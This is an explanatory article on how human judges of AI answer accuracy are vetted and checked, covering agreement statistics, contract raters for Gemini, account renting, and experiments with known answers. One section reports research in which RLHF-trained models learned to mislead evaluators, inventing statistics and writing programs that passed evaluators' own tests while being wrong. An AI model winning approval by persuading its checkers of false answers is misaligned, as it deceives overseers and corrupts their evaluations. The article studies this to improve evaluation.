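# Who checks the people who judge whether AI answers are true, and how they could be certified

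## What it means to check a judge of truth

AI companies, researchers and news organisations rely on people to judge whether AI answers are accurate, and those people sometimes disagree. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, imagines a public-service chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because its eligibility rules are right. Another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. They disagree because they are judging different things, not because either made a mistake. Tallam would let the institution that runs the chatbot decide, since someone in authority has to say what the answer was supposed to help the citizen do, and a majority vote among a contractor's staff cannot settle that.

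An evaluator is any person whose judgment of an AI answer's accuracy helps to train, test, rank or report on the system. Many evaluators are raters, people whom a company pays, usually through a contractor, to score answers by written instructions. Companies train models on these judgments. Researchers use them to settle which answers count as correct in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. News organisations publish them in reports on how far the public can trust AI assistants. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) documents a newer use, in which researchers have an AI model do the judging and use people to check whether it judges well. At EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, the share of papers in which people and AI models judged the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

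The employer or research team that hired the evaluators usually checks them too, and sometimes the team checks itself. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), a study of whether AI models can spot fabricated claims, two authors settled the disputed labels. They discussed the cases "without undergoing any special preparation", and their co-authors approved the result.

### The four checks

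An employer has four main ways to check evaluators. It can select them, train them, mix questions with known answers into their work, and have several of them judge the same item, with someone to settle disagreements.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends that candidates pass a qualification test before they start. The paper is less favorable to screening people by how many tasks they have completed or how often past clients accepted their work, because a high threshold pushes workers into badly paid jobs to build up a record.

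Training can take weeks and still leave much disagreement. Mei and colleagues read research papers and answered 37 questions about each, many as simple as whether the paper gives the number of raters. Newcomers answered the questions for ten papers alone, discussed the differences one to one with the lead authors, and then coded five more. After three weeks everyone had reached 73% agreement. One of the lead authors then spot-checked 105 of the papers the others had coded.

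A gold question is a task whose correct judgment is already settled. Khan, in *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, describes a system for three annotators who transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique and extract facts from them. Each batch of 30 recordings includes three that doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator have already done, and the annotator being tested cannot tell which three. The software scores the new work against a frozen copy of the trusted answers, so later corrections to those answers never change an old score. The pass marks are 85% for transcription and 90% for translation and fact extraction, which Khan calls educated guesses. The other 27 recordings have no trusted answers, and a reviewer reads that work and accepts it or sends it back with comments.

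Judges can also be checked by having other people rate the same claims. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators judged whether evidence supported or refuted each claim in a set of AI answers, for about $7.50 per claim. The researchers then merged the three verdicts, letting any verdict backed by evidence override "not enough information", and this procedure settled 98% of the factuality labels. Two further annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels matched on 94%. The second pair worked from the passage used for the original judgment, so their agreement is evidence that the verdict follows from the passage, but little evidence that the first group found the right passage.

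When evaluators still disagree, another person or a panel has to decide, which is called adjudication. Many teams skip this step. Among the papers in which Mei and colleagues found any method for resolving disagreements, 38% took a majority vote, 24% averaged the scores, and 17% had evaluators reach a consensus. Tallam objects that voting hides the cause of the dispute. A reviewer who overlooked a date needs correcting, but if the rubric (the written list of criteria) omitted deadlines, it needs rewriting and someone should recheck the earlier batches.

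It is hard to know how often researchers apply these checks, because many don't report them. Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read in full, 46% reported how often evaluators agreed, about 30% explained how disagreements were resolved, and 22% described any quality-control procedure. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract similar details about 2,667 rating tasks. Researchers said how they recruited people for 90.4% of the tasks, mentioned training for 18.7%, and released their guidelines for 34.1%. They documented less when they used people to evaluate models than when they used them to build datasets, although the main claims of a model evaluation often depend on those people's judgments. Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that researchers may have done checks they didn't report, but readers can hardly give them credit for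 those checks.

### Agreement and accuracy

Having several evaluators independently rate the same items shows how often they reach the same verdict, which is called inter-rater agreement. It measures reliability, the consistency of judgments across evaluators or over time. Validity is whether the judgments measure what they are meant to measure, which here is factual accuracy. If five reviewers all follow the same incomplete rule, their judgments can be consistent but wrong.

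Even as a measure of reliability, the raw percentage misleads. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a statistics text on a University of York website, gives the example of two observers who agreed on 68% of their subjects although their ratings had no connection with each other. They agreed that often because both used one category heavily. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

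kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers as follows.

| | Rater B: true | Rater B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: true | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: false | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 + 5 = 90 of the 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater says "true" 90% of the time. If they chose verdicts at random at that rate, both would say "true" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both would say "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is the fraction of the gap between chance and perfect agreement that the raters close, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44.

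This matters for AI answers because evaluators often find most of them correct. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) shows how little a high percentage can prove. Three people reviewed an AI judge's verdicts on the factual claims in 100 responses, and endorsed 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts. Yet the third person's agreement with the other two was close to what chance alone would produce, and the researchers declined to treat the exercise as proof that the AI judge was reliable.

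Kappa can also mislead in the other direction, by giving good raters a low score when most of the answers fall in one category, as Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014). Suppose 95 of 100 answers are true, and two raters are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. They will agree on about 82 answers, but they would agree on about 76 by chance alone, so kappa is only about 0.25.

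A high agreement score doesn't show that the raters are good either. Suppose both raters believe that a superseded deadline is still in force, and 20 of the 100 answers give the old date. Both mark those 20 true. They also agree on the other 80, marking 60 true and 20 false. Observed agreement is 1.0, chance agreement is 0.68, and kappa is 0.32 ÷ 0.32 = 1.0, even though one verdict in five is wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter describe the extreme case, in which two raters who are wrong every time also score 1.0. Khan chose gold questions over agreement for this reason, since with only three annotators, a word that all of them mishear looks like consensus.

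### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Gold questions need known answers, which much of the work lacks. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each rater's error rates without them. They were working with patient records, where several doctors may take the same history and nobody knows the true response. For each possible correct answer, the method estimates how often each rater gives each response, such as how often they say "true" when the answer is false. It alternates two steps. First, it uses the current error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is for every item. Then it uses those probabilities to recalculate everyone's error rates and the overall share of each answer. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The most probable answer can differ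 from the majority's choice. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two mediocre raters choose category 1 for an item and a better one chooses category 2. Given those shares and each rater's error rates, category 2 has a probability of 0.89.

The method assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. If three of five raters share a false belief, the first step treats their agreement as strong evidence that the belief is true. The second step then marks the two dissenters as error-prone, which gives the three still more weight in the next round. *Max-MIG* (2019) describes a realistic case in which junior experts advised by the same senior expert make the same mistakes and bias the estimates. It offers an alternative that tolerates such juniors but still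 assumes that the senior experts err independently of one another.

Tests on AI judges suggest that their tendency to make overlapping errors is a practical problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of seven models from different families was worth about 1.93 independent judges. The Dawid-Skene method got 70.7% of items right on one of four datasets, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, though it did slightly better than the vote on another. *JABER* (2026) tries to estimate the judges' shared bias alongside the correctness of each label. Human raters who learned from the same guidelines or look things up on the same websites can easily make the same errors too.

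### Qualification, certification and accreditation

One organisation can do all of these checks itself. A qualification is an employer's or project's own test, so outsiders can learn from it only that the employer or project was satisfied. Certification, by contrast, is a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons", according to the international definition quoted by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) in *What is certification?* (2021). For an evaluator, that would mean a formal statement, by a body other than the employer, that the person meets a published standard.

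Accreditation, one level above certification, is a formal finding that a certifying body is competent and impartial. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry based on the 2020 edition of the vocabulary standard, explicitly excludes accreditation from the meaning of certification. Bodies that certify people have their own international standard. The organisations at the top also change. The IAF stopped operating on 1 January 2026, and its website now sends readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

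### The regress of checkers

Each of these levels relies on people whose own judgment needs checking. Gold questions test the rater, but a doctor or a senior annotator wrote the answer key. An adjudicator settles disputes, but somebody chose the adjudicator. A certifier can vouch for all of them, and an accreditor can vouch for the certifier, but the accreditor's judgment can be questioned too. In a footnote, Passonneau and Carpenter respond to colleagues who think one trustworthy annotator is enough, writing that this "begs the question of how trust is assessed."

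In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) examines the closely related philosophical problem of how a layperson who cannot judge a subject can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He traces the question to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

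Experts' arguments help a layperson a little. Someone who can't assess the premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, though Goldman warns that a practised debater can create the same impression. Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

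Goldman's treatment of agreement between experts parallels the trouble with Dawid-Skene. If an expert endorses 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones, her endorsement multiplies the odds that a statement is true by four, so even odds become a probability of 80%. Endorsement by an equally accurate, independent second expert multiplies the odds by four again, raising the probability to 94%. If the second expert simply repeats whatever the first believes, the probability stays at 80%, however accurate he is. Goldman shows that even with partial copying, the second opinion adds nothing if the second expert is as likely to agree with the first when she endorses a false statement as when she endorses a true one. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we may presume independence until we have reason to doubt it. Goldman disagreed because people in one field so often learn from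 the same few authorities.

On his account, credentials are another form of agreement, because authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods, and accept the facts, that the authorities regard as fundamental. People whose job is to judge truth would likewise pass an examination by matching its answer key, so a certifier that firmly holds a false belief would pass the candidates who share it. The same mechanism makes capture possible, in which groups that want particular verdicts gain control of the body that judges or certifies.

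Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because they can end the regress. A claim that only an expert can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Few people now could work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. Laypeople can therefore recognise that an expert is competent if she keeps getting such claims right, even though they couldn't have assessed the claims themselves beforehand. If she then trains others and vouches for them, her record gives people some reason to trust their credentials. On this view, certification makes sense as long as the chain of vouching leads back to someone whose answers were tested in this way.

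Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can use Goldman's criteria as Goldman intends. To judge whether a consensus is suspiciously uniform, for example, one has to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other, which takes expertise in the field. Levy grants that people often use the criteria well. But they use them to decide which new sources to trust based on the sources they already trust, and someone who starts with the wrong sources will do this just as easily.

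An employer of evaluators has one advantage over Goldman's layperson. Goldman notes that a juror cannot go out and collect the track records of the expert witnesses, but an employer can use gold questions to build a record for every rater. The record's value depends on what settled the answer key. If it was a published document, a measurement or an event that has since happened, the score is evidence of accuracy. Khan's keys come from trusted colleagues who listened to the same recordings, so strictly speaking, a score against them measures agreement with those colleagues. For a dispute like the one over the missing deadline, no key exists until somebody decides whether an accurate answer has to be complete.

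## Contract raters for Google's Gemini

Google gets many of its ratings of Gemini, its AI model and chatbot, from people it does not employ. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employs raters in the United States under a contract with Google and takes on more through staffing agencies. It had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). An organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union, which is trying to unionize the raters, estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

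### Hiring and review

GlobalLogic had long managed "generalist raters" for Google's search engine. In 2023 it added "super raters" for AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. By that summer it was hiring up to 20 people a week. Super raters usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25, had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade when a recruiter looking for teachers messaged him on LinkedIn. He graded and rewrote AI answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products.

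Fraizer describes this recruitment but mentions no entry test and no procedure for settling disagreements between raters. The best-documented check is therefore selection by degree, a weak check for this job. A doctorate in history is some evidence that a rater can judge an answer about history, but the prompts come from every field.

The accounts also give little detail about who reviews the work. Levario rose to lead a team of super raters, and in 2025 GlobalLogic planned to make low-level leaders like him oversee performance reviews. Content moderators on the Google contract have to maintain 97% accuracy, but that number means little unless we know who decides the correct answer.

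GlobalLogic also forbade the moderators to ask each other too many questions. The rule came during a dispute over union organizing. It could help keep their judgments independent, but moderators who can't discuss an unclear instruction may never find out that they read it differently.

*Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports Google's statement that it chooses suppliers carefully and audits their compliance with its code of conduct. Those audits concern how suppliers behave, so a supplier could pass one even if its raters regularly approved wrong answers.

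### Pay, deadlines and dismissals

Generalist raters start at $16 an hour. Super raters hired through subcontractors reportedly earn $18 to $22, compared with $28 to $32 for those hired directly, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), which draws on reporting by Wired.

Complaints about time go back to Gemini's predecessor, Bard. According to a 2023 Bloomberg report quoted by OSnews, raters without specific expertise were judging answers about medication doses and state laws, with deadlines as short as three minutes. That is little time to find a reliable source for a dose and compare the answer with it.

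The Guardian heard similar complaints when it interviewed Google's raters in September 2025. Futurism reports that one of them felt pressure to work faster while handling text about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined a patient sitting in a car, googling the words she was editing. In later Guardian interviews, AI raters objected to "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits", and to judging medical answers they weren't qualified to assess. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, whose writer had done such work for several third-party companies, also reports that the time allowed was too short.

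Workers who talk to reporters are often the unhappy ones, and none of these interviews includes an error rate. Still, raters have complained about time for at least two years, both before and after a change of product.

Raters who object have reason to worry about their jobs. In January 2025 Levario and other union members sent colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours, and soon afterwards fired him. He and a colleague filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces the right to organize. More than 200 contractors lost their jobs in August 2025. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked for a reason and was told only that the project was ramping down. Workers call the dismissals retaliation. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that GlobalLogic and its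 subcontractors, as the employers, are responsible for working conditions.

Mass dismissals also hurt quality control, because a rater's accuracy record is of no further use once the rater has gone.

### The rule on skipping prompts

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip prompts far outside their knowledge, such as those requiring "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" that they lacked. Google then changed the instruction, as TechCrunch discovered from internal guidance and Engadget reported in *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. The new text read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could now skip a prompt only if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful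 and needed a special consent form.

One rater objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

Google replied that raters give feedback on style, format and other things as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", but taken together help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood, which might be the formatting.

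This argument has some merit, because a person who knows no chemistry can still see that a table is broken. A partial rating doesn't distort the accuracy figure if the form scores accuracy separately, raters can leave that score blank, and whoever compiles the results ignores the blanks. Under the old rule, a prompt that every rater skipped got no rating at all, a weakness Google did not mention.

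However, GlobalLogic's raters do score answers for truthfulness, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. A rater who understands half of an answer can find errors only in that half. If the rater must still give a truthfulness score, the other half in effect counts as correct. The same problem is harder to see when raters give only an overall score or pick the better of two answers, because a fluent wrong answer can win on style and nobody can later tell that accuracy played no part. The rater's note helps only if somebody uses it when combining the scores.

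Averaging many ratings doesn't fix this, because averaging only cancels mistakes that fall in both directions, and a missed error always raises the score. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers, 800 on general subjects and 200 on specialist ones. The model is right on 95% of the general answers and 70% of the specialist ones, so its true accuracy is (760 + 140) ÷ 1,000 = 90%. If the raters catch every general error and no specialist error, they report (760 + 200) ÷ 1,000 = 96%. If engineers then raise specialist accuracy from 70% to 90%, true accuracy rises to 94%, but the reported figure stays at 96%. If the raters leave the specialist answers blank, they report 95%, which is correct for general subjects but doesn't measure accuracy in medicine or law. Real raters will catch some errors and miss others, and only experiments with known answers can show how many they miss.

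Google used the word "directly" in its reply, which doesn't rule out an indirect effect. A company that measures its systems with ratings presumably uses the results to choose between versions of a model, so an inflated score could lead it to choose the worse one even if no rating entered the training data. Google described the raters' role more broadly in 2023. It told Bloomberg that its testing, training and feedback processes were meant "to emphasize factuality" and that it wasn't relying only on raters to improve the AI, as Fortune (2023) reported, which implies that raters were one of the means of improving it. Levario's job also included rewriting answers and drafting training instructions, which a statement about ratings doesn't cover.

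Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which tests whether an answer is accurate according to a text supplied with the question. The benchmark can't replace a pharmacist's judgment of an answer about doses when no such text comes with the prompt. The new rule would matter much less if a specialist also rated every prompt that a generalist had rated in part, but Google did not promise that in its reply to Engadget.

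### What changed in 2026

Google still uses human raters. In September 2026, Schwartz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that there were thousands of them across search and AI results combined. Neither Google nor GlobalLogic appears to have said publicly whether the skip rule still applies. Software may be taking over some of the work. Internal documents that Wired reviewed in 2025 suggested that GlobalLogic was developing AI that could automate rating.

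On 8 April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google was a joint employer of contract staff at Accenture, another of its suppliers, and ordered Google to bargain with their union (Smith, *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*, 2026). Google maintains that it is not their employer. Both Google and the union have since gone to appeals courts (Bloomberg Law, *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case*, 2026). The ruling covers writers and analysts, not GlobalLogic's raters, but if it survives, Google will find it harder to argue that conditions at a contractor are solely the contractor's responsibility.

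### False credentials and rented accounts

GlobalLogic at least appears to know who its raters are. Other companies in the trade recruit online and very quickly, partly because AI firms now want lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade answers. Hornstein and Weinberg describe this demand in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

Entry requirements can be strict, but they may not be enforced. Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI, asked one journalist for a degree from a "Top 50 University", a grade average, a background check, a video interview and an exam, according to his account in The Tynan Files. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes what Inc. magazine found in internal documents from Scale's "Bulba Experts" program, which supplied training data to Google between March 2023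 and April 2024. Projects called for specific degrees, but a former manager who reviewed contributors' work said nobody verified them. Inc. found that contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT, and many still got paid. The manager recalled that another department once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team.

Scale removed people it caught, though some came back by disguising their location. Its memos also called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela. The company told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards caught spam before it reached customers. That is possible, since a company that was filtering spam would also have documents complaining about it. The former manager said there were too few people to do the filtering. An audit of the work Google received could show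 whether spam got through.

Scale's records were sometimes wrong about who was cheating. Spreadsheets it left open to the public labelled workers "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and other files named people it had "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

Verifying a rater's degree is of little use if somebody else does the work. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover among people who trade Outlier accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so a European or American account is worth more than a Kenyan one. A man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an account in a reporter's assumed Spanish name, routing his connection through a Spanish home address so that he would seem to be in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo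 identification. They also paid $100 for another account, but the seller demanded $50 more and never handed it over.

Next they advertised for people to work an account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six Kenyans discussed the offer. One said that the Canadian owner of his current account gave him 50%. Another said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out how it was finding them.

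The reporters never saw anyone complete a task on a rented account, so the evidence is mostly traders' claims and screenshots. If the man was telling the truth, the 40 blocked accounts suggest that Outlier's checks catch many such accounts. Outlier declined to say whether it can be certain who does the work, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behavior on the platform for signs of fraud.

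An accuracy record belongs to an account, so if the owner passes the entry exam and a series of strangers does the rating, neither the exam nor the record describes the person whose judgment the AI company is buying. Ratings from a rented account can still be good. One of the Kenyans offered expertise in mathematics, and he may well judge a proof better than the account's owner.

### Raters who let a chatbot judge

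Raters can also hand the work to an AI model. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for doing this. Some of those projects involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

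OpenAI's projects have contractors who review other contractors. Under an internal document, these reviewers may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. A few years earlier, Scale had recommended a detector called ZeroGPT to its supervisors. The OpenAI reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, chatbot-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a rater why they suspect AI use, because that would teach people what to hide. As a result, a rater under false suspicion has nothing specific to rebut.

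These signs are mostly features of prose, so a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is more accurate and then clicks on it leaves no prose to inspect. Some employers therefore monitor raters' screens. A rater whom New Scientist calls Bob used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job catching others who did. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that his employer's software took screenshots at random moments, and that some showed ChatGPT open in another tab. Another rater, "Alice", said that only careless people get caught.

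Nobody in these accounts knows how common the practice is. The best-known measurement is from 2023, when researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology hired 44 crowd workers and checked their submissions for signs of ChatGPT. They estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates. The sample was small, and the estimate is now dated because both chatbots and people's skill at disguising their use have improved.

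hCaptcha, a company that sells protection against bots, ran a different test on the freelance site Upwork. It posted a job with a screening question and found that nearly 80% of the bids used a language model. AI had written every answer to the screening question, and every answer was wrong. The question therefore still did its job, but only because the models failed it. A better model would have got all those applicants through.

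Gold questions have the same weakness, because a rater who relays a good chatbot's verdicts may score higher than an honest colleague. They do work well against the contractor who told Cox about sometimes choosing at random, or picking the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. When a rater chooses between two answers, random picks match the answer key about half the time, and deliberate sabotage almost never does.

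Raters' use of a chatbot is a problem even if the chatbot is usually right. The company is paying for a judgment independent of AI, and raters who consult the same model will share its mistakes. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that even 10% human data may be enough to stop a model from collapsing when it trains on AI-written text. The same share of independent raters would not protect verdicts, because if nine raters in ten relay the same wrong answer, a majority vote will overrule the tenth.

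Alice felt no guilt. She said companies that want quality data should offer quality contracts instead of very low pay and projects that end without warning. Some Chinese platforms use payment to control quality, often paying only after the work meets a preset standard, according to the ADM+S Centre. This makes spam much less profitable, but honest workers there often spend hours on tasks they are never paid for.

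## Experiments that test raters against known answers

Several research teams have measured how often raters approve wrong answers, by giving them items whose correct verdict was already known.

### Wrong answers that raters approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training a model on raters' approval makes it better at its task or only better at winning their approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model on approval. People judge a set of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and developers adjust the main model until its answers score well with the reward model.

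The researchers had people judge a model's answers from before and after training on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer with the passage in front of them. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so hardly anyone could have read a whole one in that time. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using tests they wrote themselves. People without a time limit had produced the answer keys. Three to five readers had settled each question, and each programming problem had 34 tests on average. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

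The evaluators approved far more wrong answers after training:

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model built on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, 58.5% of the evaluators' verdicts on the trained model were wrong, which is worse than chance. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of evaluators did worse after the model was trained, so the problem wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

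The evaluators' comments show how the trained models persuaded them. One model invented statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The models' arguments were also more consistent after training. Before, a model might start by arguing for answer A and end up defending answer B, which alerted evaluators to the error. One faulty program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, but it passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it, and the evaluator was then certain that it worked.

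Training on approval can produce this effect because a model can raise its approval score either by being right more often or by fooling more people with its wrong answers. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. Raters then approve 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% of its answers. If its wrong answers become persuasive enough that raters approve 65% of them, its overall approval rises to 77.5% with no change in accuracy. Training favors whichever improvement is easier, and on hard questions that may be persuasion. Wen and colleagues checked this explanation by training models on correctness instead. Those models became more accurate, and approval of their wrong answers rose much less.

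Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training has this result. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the code from Wen's study and found that the reward models had never seen the passages. The main model had seen only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model without that information can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learns to sound convincing. When they supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. Wen's team replied that cut-off texts and poorly informed judges are realistic features of such training.

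Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Their criticism concerns how a model becomes persuasive. It does not affect the finding that raters approved about two-thirds of the well-argued wrong answers even with the passage in front of them, or the finding that, before training, evaluators already approved more than 40% of the wrong answers about passages.

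### Confident wording

A model can make a wrong answer sound right without special training. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions that made some answers assertive and others hesitant. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer and could look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

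The crowd workers reported factual errors least often in assertive answers, where the authors found them most often. The workers reported errors in 2.2% of these answers and the authors in 24.6%. For hesitant answers the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%, and for answers written with no instruction about tone they were 4.3% and 20.3%.

The authors used their own judgments as the answer key, and they expected tone to matter. They call their labels "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". The sample works out to about 60 answers for each instruction, so the 24.6% is roughly 14 answers. The gap between the crowd's ratings and the authors' is too wide for sample size to explain, but the exact effect of tone is less certain.

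These workers would have passed the usual checks. All had a 100% approval record from earlier jobs. In a first round with a similar set-up, which included some answers to a different question, workers marked those answers down more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. Their agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

That first round also showed that accuracy can count for little in an overall score. A separate group gave each answer a single score. Refusals to answer lowered these scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

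Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people hard geography questions with the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied too much on confident replies in every language tested. They were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese-speaking rater may be less cautious about hedged replies. The participants were acting as users, though, and raters whose job is to check answers might be more careful.

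### Disputes between crowd workers and a search-using model

In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a language model system that splits a long answer into individual facts and checks each with Google Search. Its verdicts on about 16,000 facts matched those of crowd workers in an earlier study 72% of the time. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements and found that the model was right in 76 and the crowd workers in 19.

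The researchers decided those 100 cases themselves and could search the whole internet, while the crowd workers had checked biographies against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia omits a fact that a newspaper confirms, a worker who marked it unsupported followed the instructions but was still counted as wrong. Some of the model's lead may therefore come from its wider choice of sources, which the researchers also had.

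The comparison also doesn't show whether the 72% of verdicts on which model and crowd agreed were correct, because both can make the same mistake. If all of them were, the crowd's overall accuracy would be about 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.19 = 77% and the model's about 93%, so these figures are upper limits.

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a similar AI checker and compared it with crowd workers, using an answer key for every item. The items were 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the key. The researchers reviewed some of these verdicts and found them very accurate. Against this key, the AI checker scored 87.7%, individual crowd workers 75.1%, and a majority vote of crowd workers 80.6%.

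The AI gave a confidence level with each verdict, based on how often it reached the same verdict when run repeatedly. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was less accurate than the crowd's majority, at 60.5% compared with 71.3%. Using the crowd for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off for low confidence on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new material.

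### When AI help turns into deference

Raters can also see the AI checker's findings while they work. Jain and colleagues divided crowd workers into ten groups and showed each a different amount of the checker's output. One group saw none of it, one saw only search results and quotations from websites, and others also saw the checker's reasoning, verdict or confidence.

On the 280 difficult sentences, workers without help were right 67.3% of the time. Workers given search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help. They did better than workers without help when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% vs. 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% vs. 61.5%).

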